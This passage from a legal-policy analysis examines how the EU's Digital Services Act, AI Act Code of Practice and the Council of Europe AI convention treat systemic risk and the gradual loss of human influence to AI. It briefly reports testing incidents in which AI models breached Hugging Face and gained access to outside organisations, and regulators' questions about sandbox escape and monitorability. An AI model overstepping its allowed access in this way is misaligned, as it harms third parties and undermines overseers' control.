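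Kommerskollegium is less convincing when it describes the DSA as mainly a law about content. As Rijo emphasises, the duty to assess risk covers the design of a service, and the Commission had objected to TikTok's design two months before Kommerskollegium's analysis appeared. Officials can evidently act against lawful design when they can point to an effect on individuals.

Product safety law has a similar limit. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a safe product presents only the minimum risks compatible with its use, including risks to mental health. An AI toy that caused anxiety or ruined children's sleep could therefore be unsafe. But Kommerskollegium finds that the rules work only if the psychological risk is concrete, immediate and attributable to the product. A slow change in what millions of people believe doesn't meet those conditions.

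Responsibility is also split between authorities. Market surveillance bodies inspect products and platform regulators supervise services, but societal risks have "no single regulatory owner". Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons would predict that regulators neglect such risks.

Lund proposes fuller use of the DSA rather than a new law. She wants the Commission to treat recommender systems and designs that maximise engagement as central systemic risks, and to give supervisors better data. Drugs, food additives and financial products are already assessed before sale, and their makers still innovate. Using existing law is quicker than passing a new one. It is also safer here than it was for the US endangerment finding, because "civic discourse" is in the DSA's text and doesn't have to be read into a vaguer phrase.

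The approach can't extend the DSA to ministries and employers, where much of the loss of influence would happen. Kommerskollegium also says, reasonably, that officials should be able to monitor, measure and verify the effects of any new measure, and nobody yet knows how to do that for civic discourse.

### Pressure on lawful speech

In August 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, was about to interview Donald Trump, a candidate in the American election, live on the site. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter reminding Musk of X's duty to mitigate harmful content during major political debates. The Commission said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or his colleagues. Breton resigned the following month over a different dispute.

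This gave opponents of the DSA strong evidence. An official can use a vague duty to put pressure on a company without winning a case, because a company that faces a fine of up to 6% of its turnover may decide that a controversial post isn't worth the risk. If it removes the post, the user may never learn why. The Commission is also a political body, unlike Ofcom, and its leaders have their own views about which debates are healthy. In December 2025 the US government barred Breton and four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, from entering the country, accusing them of censoring Americans.

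The Act contains some protection, since it also treats excessive deletion as a risk and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Lund also mentions free expression as a reason lawmakers find these risks hard to regulate. China is a cautionary example in her comparison of countries. It regulates the influence of algorithms on society directly and can intervene quickly, but through state control and without due process.

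Even with protections for speech, it is unclear what the duty requires. Meta's policy of showing people fewer political posts, for example, might calm public debate or stifle it. One official could plausibly say the policy reduces the risk to civic discourse, while another could say it creates that risk. A company can't know in advance which view the Commission will take, the same problem of fair notice that troubled the judges in LabMD.

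Article 34 carries much less of this danger than Article 35 because it requires companies to measure and publish, as Haugen's list of viral posts would, rather than decide which posts people should see more often. The Commission can enforce the two duties separately, as it did when it fined Temu for its assessment alone. It could ask every large news and search service for a figure like N, and fine those that refused or made it up, without saying what the figure should be.

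## The EU AI Act: models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates "systemic risk", but it places the duties on the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Those companies must assess and reduce risks to "the society as a whole". The rest of the definition is much narrower than that phrase, which sounds broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, and a Code of Practice written in 2025 narrowed it further. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. By early December it had requested information but had not opened a formal case.

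### The definition in Article 3(65)

The Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The same model might decide benefit claims for a ministry, screen loans for a bank and write summaries for a newspaper. The Act defines systemic risk only for models of this kind.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Anyone who wants to bring gradual disempowerment under the Act must therefore first show that a lawful loss of influence is a harm, which Smuha's definition also left open.

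The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears.

The next clause requires "a significant impact on the Union market". This is an odd test for damage to democracy, but the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate its internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from bad effects that have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable", whether on people's rights, their health and safety, public security or society as a whole. So nobody needs to have been hurt, and harm to society counts even without an individual victim.

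Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the firms that build products on it to the people who use those products. The handover example fits this clause well, because five suppliers' models reach every ministry, bank, employer and newsroom in the country.

The condition about high-impact capabilities is the hardest for the example to meet. Suppose only the best models can assess a benefit claim reliably in the first year, but a cheap one can by the fourth. If the country's organisations make a fifth of their handovers in the first three years and the rest later, four-fifths of their dependence will rest on capabilities that are no longer specific to advanced models. Harder work, such as drafting a national budget, would still need the best models for a while. The definition would therefore cover the first few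 organisations to hand over each kind of work, but not the many that do so later.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Article 51 sets out two ways in which a model can come under these rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

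6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the threshold. California's threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher.

To contest the presumption, a developer has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power that went into it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves.

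The second way is for the Commission to designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can do so if the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

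That presumption could be useful in the handover example. If every ministry came to rely on a cheap, unremarkable model, the Commission could designate it because of its reach. But on a literal reading, the developer would then have to assess risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which this model doesn't have, and not the risks of the ministries' reliance on it.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

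A developer of a designated model has four main duties under Article 55. It must evaluate the model with the best available methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly (Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion (activeMind.legal's *Article 55*).

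The Act gives few details on how to do any of this and leaves them to a code of practice, which the Commission appointed independent experts to write. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Developers may comply with the Act in other ways, but following the Code is the simplest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

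A company that signs the Code must identify the systemic risks its model poses, estimate their probability and severity, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with the model until it has reduced that risk. It must do this before release and again when circumstances change. These obligations are strong, so developers had good reason to care which risks the Code would list.

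### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The entry on persuasion was very broad, with examples that included election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oligopolisation of knowledge". The last of these describes the news in the handover example almost exactly, because all the newsrooms come to write with models from the same few suppliers.

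By the third draft, in March 2025, only four risks were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, which also included risks to democratic processes. Later that month, several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. They protested that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which they said they had never intended. They called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code that no parliament had voted on.

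The final Code met them part of the way. Its Appendix 1.4, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies the same four risks, which every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Appendix 1.1 gives examples they must consider, including risks to democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power". Each company then decides for itself which of these risks its model poses.

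The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition covers only control of models, so it leaves out the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In the handover example, the ministry can shut its model down at any time, but it would then have no way of paying benefits the next morning. The people in the example gradually lose control of their institutions even though they still control every model.

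The entry on manipulation is also narrower than in the first draft. It now covers the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Accurate news is not a strategic distortion, so the entry does not apply to it even if all of it comes from similar models.

### What a company would conclude about gradual disempowerment

Appendix 1.2 sets out how companies should judge whether a risk outside the four is systemic. The essential characteristics repeat the Act's definition, so the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six further characteristics count in favour of classing a risk as systemic.

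Gradual disempowerment has some of these characteristics. It grows with a model's reach and might well increase as models become more capable. One loss can also lead to another, as when lower revenue from wage taxes gives a government less reason to listen to workers. It is also hard to reverse once the trained staff have gone. The Code describes such risks as needing "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", as rebuilding a ministry's expertise from nothing would.

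The other two characteristics don't fit the handovers, which take ten years and involve thousands of organisations. One is "high velocity", meaning the risk can materialise faster than anyone can respond. The other is "asymmetric impact", where a small number of actors or events sets off the damage. A risk doesn't need all six characteristics, but these two show what sort of event the drafters mostly had in mind.

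A conscientious developer could still find plenty of support in the Code for taking the subject seriously. The Code lists the number of business users and end-users, and the level of human oversight, among the sources of systemic risk. According to its introduction, companies should consider how current adoption rates might continue. Developers may interview members of the public about a model's effects on them. For most risks, signatories must define "measurable" levels based on what the model can do, including at least one it has not yet reached. If such levels don't suit a risk outside the four, signatories may use other criteria, so the difficulty of measuring lost influence would not by itself exclude the subject.

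A less willing developer could easily leave this risk out by writing that thousands of older models can also decide a benefit claim, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would probably be right about the law. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could ask for a better explanation. But it would have trouble showing that the company had broken a duty, because the sentence it would have to dispute comes almost word for word from the Act.

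### An incident report for the handover example

A company must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

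Measure 9.2 of the Code lists what the company must report. The table shows how one of the five suppliers might try to fill in the main items in the tenth year of the handover example.

| Required information | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | It began with the first claims system in year one and has not ended |
| Harm, and the victim or affected group | Officials can no longer work without AI; the group is the whole population, most of whom get quicker service |
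| Chain of events | Thousands of lawful purchases, along with retirements and posts left empty |
| Model involved | Dozens of models from five suppliers, most of them since replaced |
| What the company has done in response | Nothing, because its models work as specified |
| Root cause, including the model's outputs | Correct decisions, delivered cheaply |
| Patterns found through monitoring | Steadily rising use |

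The form is more flexible than the definition of a catastrophe in SB 53. The company may estimate the dates, name a group instead of an individual victim and describe an indirect chain of events. Some of the answers in the table would be informative, particularly the last one.

But no supplier would send the report, because nothing in the table is a serious incident. The deadlines confirm that the drafters were thinking of sudden events. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The suppliers in the example have known about their involvement since they signed the contracts, and there is no later day when they learn that something has gone wrong.

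Breaches of fundamental rights are the most likely exception, but a court would first have to recognise that claimants have a right to have a person decide their claims. If it did so in year seven, every automated decision would become a breach, and the suppliers would have something to report.

The Code improves on the Digital Services Act by making companies keep records for longer. Companies must keep incident documents for at least five years, and technical documents about a model for at least ten years after it goes on the market. With the AI Office's help, a researcher in the tenth year of the handovers could therefore still learn how the first ministry's model worked.

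### Manipulation and harm that accumulates

Article 5 bans some uses of AI, whatever model they rely on. The ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the conditions for this ban, all of which must be met. Someone must sell or use an AI system, and the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

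Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory text, widens the ban to include harm to groups and harms "that may be accumulated over time". It also says that a company can break the ban without intending harm. An AI shopping assistant that deceived two million customers into overpaying by €3 a month would cost each of them only €36 a year, but €72 million a year in total. A regulator could at least argue that this was significant harm to a group. Britain's Online Safety Act covers effects that build up over time for one person, and Recital 29 appears to cover harm that builds up across a group as well.

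It therefore matters which kinds of harm a regulator may add up. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines define significant harm broadly, to include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A citizen who has less influence over the government has suffered none of these. The word "include" leaves room for other kinds, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's goal as ensuring that individuals can keep making autonomous decisions.

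The handover example also lacks a manipulative technique. The ministry bought its system openly, and claimants know why they like it. The company that ranks the news comes closest to using such a technique, because a ranking system designed to hold people's attention can change their behaviour without their noticing. But the regulator would still have to show that the design was manipulative or deceptive, not just good at finding articles people wanted to read. Recital 29 adds that a company may not be responsible for distortion that comes from outside its system and that it could not have foreseen. This would help any supplier whose effect depended on what the others were doing.

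EU liability law has moved in a similar direction. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This deals with much of what Smuha calls the knowledge gap problem. But the product must still have been defective, and a person must have suffered death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or data loss.

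### Ministries and banks as users of AI

The rules on systemic risk apply to developers, but the AI Act also has rules for organisations that use AI in sensitive areas. It classes systems as "high-risk" if they decide who gets public benefits, who is creditworthy or who is hired. Most of the ministries, banks and employers in the handover example would therefore have duties, which sets the Act apart from the DSA and SB 53.

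Article 27 will require public bodies, and banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using such a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the duty starts on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is inviting comments on a draft template until 15 January. Organisations will have to update the assessment if relevant elements change and notify a national authority of the results. The duty resembles Smuha's 2021 proposal, but it concerns the rights of the people affected by a single system. Unlike the 1978 rule on cumulative impacts, which applied to US agencies, it does not require an organisation to consider what its own system adds to the effects of everyone else's.

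The Act's requirement for human oversight may be more useful. Organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A benefits ministry could hardly comply if nobody on its staff knew how to assess a claim, so the duty would make it keep at least some of that expertise.

How much this would protect depends on numbers that the Act leaves open. Suppose that 20,000 claims fall due each week, and that the ministry keeps ten trained overseers who could each decide 50 claims a week by hand. If it switched off its AI system, they could decide

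10 × 50 / 20,000 = 2.5%

of the claims on time. The ministry could meet its duty of oversight and still be unable to work without AI. It would, however, have ten people who could train others, which is ten more than in the original example.

### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

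The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office didn't need an accident to send these questions, and neither did the FTC when it questioned chatbot companies in 2025.

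Accidents have nevertheless shaped the Commission's priorities. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic said that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after these incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the first requests dealt with security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

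In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question concerns a trend rather than a single event, but the trend is in the models themselves, not in what societies use them for.

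As of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was "currently assessing" OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October that a formal case would face an early objection about scope. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested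 that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The objection has some force if the model had never been sold, but less if the company was testing a new version of a model already on the market.

The objection wouldn't arise in the handover example, because every model in it is on sale. But the example has no event like a breach of Hugging Face to prompt a request. The AI Office can also act after an alert from the scientific panel, which can send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" to the EU. The panel would struggle to describe the loss of human influence in those terms, because the loss comes from many models at once.

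Campaigners mostly want the Commission to use its existing powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

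### Whether the risks should be testable

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards think the Act defines systemic risk too narrowly, mainly because it ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and frames the consequences in terms of markets. Their examples include discrimination at scale and systematic hallucination, in which models used by many organisations repeat the same falsehoods. Even a mediocre model can cause these problems, and either could badly damage institutions. They also expect risks from interactions between AI agents that would each pass a test on their own. They would widen the assessments and explicitly add collective harms.

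Another criticism from legal scholarship is that "systemic risk" in the Act is a stand-in for uncertainty. Economists often distinguish risk, whose odds can be estimated, from uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds or even all the possible outcomes. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT had gained around 100 million users, when nobody could say with confidence what such models would do. The term let them act early and keep their options open. In banking, the term draws on a history of crises, but the AI Act mostly leaves others to fill in the details. This helps explain why the negotiators and the Code's drafters could read the same text so differently in March 2025.

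The drafters had a reasonable answer to both criticisms. In their statement with the final Code (Future of Life Institute copy), the chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, because the legal definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A code cannot add duties that the Act doesn't contain. The chairs expected that the 10²⁵ threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

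Testability also protects companies because, as with SB 53, they can comply only with duties they can measure. The Code forbids a developer to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. If the Code required a developer to stop because of "concentration of power", the developer would need to know how much concentration was too much, and neither the Act nor the scientific literature provides that threshold. The DSA also lacks a threshold for effects on civic discourse. So far, the Commission has fined companies for neglecting systemic risks only in cases about illegal products, for which other laws had already set a standard.

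This is a good argument for limiting the risks that can block a release. But the critics are right that the definition leaves out most of what would happen in the handover example. It does so because of a choice about the technology, not because the effects are impossible to observe. The negotiators' letter didn't really answer the drafters either. Making democratic risks compulsory again would have required every developer to assess its own model's effect on democracy, and all five suppliers in the example could truthfully have reported that their effect was small.

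The AI Office is better placed to see the combined effect, and the Code already gives it some of the information it needs. Each developer's report on a model must describe how customers have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. Nothing obviously prevents officials from counting, across all the developers' reports, how many ministries, banks and newsrooms rely on the models. They could then see whether the total rises from year to year, which no single company can do.

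They would need staff with time for it. The chairs complained in 2025 that the office had few experts and that these constantly faced urgent deadlines, so following developments at the frontier of AI was "nobody's job". They wanted a foresight unit, and 200 people in all to implement the Act. By November 2026 the office was at least presenting its advisers with a review of technological developments, which according to Uuk covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review would have to add a count of the public offices that can no longer work without AI.

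## The Council of Europe AI convention: duties on states to protect democracy

The AI Act places most of its duties on companies, whereas the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law places its duties on governments. The Council, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU and runs the European Court of Human Rights, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty requires countries to protect democracy, an interest very close to human influence, even if nobody has suffered an injury. But it creates no court to enforce that duty, and it is not yet in force.

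### Agency and influence

Article 5(1) requires each country to have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of its democratic institutions and processes. These include the separation of powers, independent courts and access to justice. Article 5(2) requires measures that seek to protect democratic processes wherever AI is involved, including people's fair access to public debate, their participation in it and "their ability to freely form opinions".

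According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty, which is a guide and not an authoritative interpretation, Article 5 rests on the assumptions that individuals have agency, the "capacity to form an opinion and act on it", and influence, the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf". AI could strengthen or weaken both. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence in nearly this sense, and neither Section 5(n) nor SB 53 mentions people's interest in having such influence.

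The explanatory report also asks governments to consider the broader context in which people use AI. The areas it lists include welfare benefits, creditworthiness, recruitment and the selection of content by algorithms, all of which appear in the handover example. The report adds that some effects could alter the relationship between citizens and government.

Article 5(1) still fits the example awkwardly, because nobody in it uses AI *to undermine* anything. A lawyer could argue that the phrase covers effects as well as aims. If no official can work out how to change the benefit rules without the supplier's system, a newly elected government has lost some of its effectiveness, whatever the ministry intended. But most of the examples in the explanatory report involve misuse or error, such as disinformation, unlawful surveillance and foreign interference in elections.

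Article 5(2) doesn't contain that phrase, so it suits the example better. If AI writes and ranks most political news, a government might have to consider whether people still have fair access to public debate, even if every article is accurate.

Neither paragraph covers the tax figures. According to the explanatory report, the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. The preamble encourages governments to consider employment, but a preamble creates no duty. The omission is serious if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's political influence depends partly on the government's need for their taxes and labour, because that need could disappear even in a country that protects its elections and public debate.

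### A duty that needs no victim

The treaty applies to AI activities with "the potential to interfere with" human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A country without suitable measures would breach Article 5 even if nothing had gone wrong, and nobody would have to prove that a particular system had caused a particular loss. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, only victims may complain, a rule that even the Swiss association in *KlimaSeniorinnen* had to overcome.

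The treaty also makes each country responsible for applying it to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. The explanatory report extends this to public procurement, so the benefits ministry would have had duties when it bought its first claims system. The government, unlike any one supplier, signed all the ministries' contracts and could have kept count of them.

However, the handovers to AI also give the government money and freedom from public pressure. The treaty therefore relies on governments to preserve a limit on their own power. Many constitutions do the same, but they usually add courts that can overrule the government.

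Anyone who wants a remedy again needs a harm, a culprit and a cause. Article 14 requires remedies only for violations of human rights, and only so far as a country's other international obligations already call for them. Someone refused benefits by a biased system could probably complain, but a citizen who objected that the ministry could no longer work without AI would have no such right unless domestic law provided one. Article 9 requires accountability for harm to democracy as well as to individuals, but the explanatory report describes this as tracing decisions back to "specific individuals or entities", which is difficult when a ministry has lost its expertise through ten years of retirements.

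### How much governments may decide for themselves

Article 4 requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations. Article 5, on democracy, requires only measures that *seek* to ensure or protect. On an ordinary reading, a government that genuinely tried and failed would have complied with Article 5.

A government might not need to do anything new to comply. Countries must "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe explains that existing ones may be sufficient. Guidance, circulars and other measures without legal force can also count. In the tenth year of the handover example, the government could point to its election laws and a circular on the responsible use of AI, and it would be hard to show that these were not enough.

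Some of this softness is justified, because a government that had to guarantee that people formed their opinions freely would need to find out how they formed them, and might then decide that some opinions were not free. The explanatory report also states that Article 5 does not change existing standards on freedom of expression. But this concern applies much less to the government's own offices than to public debate. For example, a firm duty to keep enough trained staff to run the benefits system would not threaten anyone's freedom of speech.

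Governments have even more discretion over private companies. They must address the risks that companies create, but they can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report allows for voluntary measures. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. In the handover example, the ministries would come under the whole treaty, but the government could leave the banks, employers and newsrooms to voluntary codes.

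The declarations so far differ. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway will apply the principles to private companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them by implementing the AI Act, though it notes that other EU laws may contribute. Article 5 may therefore add little to existing law for companies in the EU. The AI Act's duties on systemic risk would not apply to an employer that replaced its payroll office with AI.

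A country also doesn't have to apply the treaty to AI that it uses to protect its national security, though it must still comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, ordinary police work remains covered. National defence is outside the treaty, as it has always been outside the Council of Europe's remit. Article 5 would therefore not apply if a government replaced most of its soldiers with autonomous weapons, even though the government would lose one of its reasons to treat people well.

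### Oversight without a court

Article 26 requires each country to set up or choose at least one body to oversee compliance. It must be independent and impartial, with enough powers, expertise and money for the job. But the explanatory report allows governments to use existing regulators, and even oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies". A data protection authority might qualify, but it would be accustomed to investigating the misuse of personal data, and the ministries in the example handle everyone's data properly.

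If a country divides the work among several bodies, the treaty requires it to help them cooperate where practicable. But the country doesn't have to make any one body responsible for the combined effect, so the neglect that Buzbee describes could still occur.

Governments would supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, which would have no fixed timetable for meeting and could make recommendations but not binding decisions. If two countries disagree about what the treaty means, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method that both accept. The treaty gives individuals no right to take a government to an international court.

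Governments have little reason to press one another on Article 5. One country's greenhouse gases warm other countries, which gives them a reason to complain. But if a country's people lose influence over their own government, most of the harm stays within that country. A neighbouring government would probably keep quiet if it wanted good relations or had automated its own ministries in the same way.

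The reporting duty is more promising. Each country must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The conference decides the format of these reports, so it could ask each government how many public offices have tested whether they can work without AI, and how many passed. Researchers could then compare the answers across countries and over time.

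### Article 16 and HUDERIA

Article 16 requires each country to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and include monitoring for harm. The explanatory report says governments should consider how long an effect would last and whether anyone could reverse it, as well as its severity and probability. They may also consider the benefits to society.

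A government can assess AI risks at two levels, according to the Council of Europe. It can classify whole categories of AI by risk, or it can have the organisations responsible for individual systems assess them. Article 16 doesn't mention cumulative effects, so a government could comply by collecting thousands of separate assessments that nobody compared.

In November 2024, the committee that drafted the treaty adopted HUDERIA, non-binding guidance on how to carry out such assessments. An organisation first examines the context in which it plans to use a system and decides whether the risks justify a fuller assessment. It then consults people the system may affect, rates possible harms by their severity, reversibility, likelihood and the number of people affected, and plans how to reduce them. None of these steps combines the results of different organisations' assessments.

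An invented case shows why that matters for reversibility. Suppose that twelve ministries each employ 50 trained assessors, and that each ministry loses all of its own once it hands their work to AI. A ministry could rebuild its team within a year if it could borrow 30 assessors from the others. When the *k*th ministry carries out its assessment, the number of assessors still working elsewhere is

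50 × (12 − k).

The first ministry finds 550 and the eleventh finds 50, so both can truthfully describe their handovers as reversible, while the twelfth finds none. Eleven of the twelve assessments would be reassuring, and correct when the ministries wrote them, but after the last handover no ministry could rebuild its team in this way.

Article 16's requirement to repeat assessments would help. If the first ministry reassessed its system every year, it would see the number of available assessors falling and could start training its own, but if it waited ten years, it would find out too late. A central body that kept a list of the remaining assessors would notice the decline sooner than any single ministry, and Article 16 leaves a government free to create one.

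Article 16(4) goes further than assessment by requiring each country to consider whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with "the functioning of democracy". This duty applies even if no one has been hurt. A government could, for example, forbid ministries to use AI for an essential service unless they could run that service without it. But each government decides which uses are incompatible, and the explanatory report advises considering bans only for unacceptable risks. A government satisfied with the shorter queues AI had brought could consider such measures without adopting any.

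### One ratification

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By early December 2026 it had one, from the EU on 15 May, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. The Treaty Database lists signatures from the EU and 20 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. Albania signed most recently, in June. CADE Project's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* also describes individual EU countries as parties, but none of them appears in the database's list.

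The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more eligible countries ratified before the end of December, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

No country has ratified the convention, so none yet has to appoint the oversight body that Article 26 requires. The EU's declarations don't name a body for Article 5 either. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, a much narrower job than protecting people's ability to affect decisions made on their behalf.

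A parliament that ratified the treaty could give a regulator that job by writing Article 5 into the regulator's mandate. It would also have to add a trigger, because Article 5 doesn't specify how much influence people may lose before anyone must act. For public services, the trigger could be a poor result in the yearly drill suggested for the benefits ministry. If the ministry could no longer decide, say, half of its claims on time without AI, the regulator could order it to train more staff.
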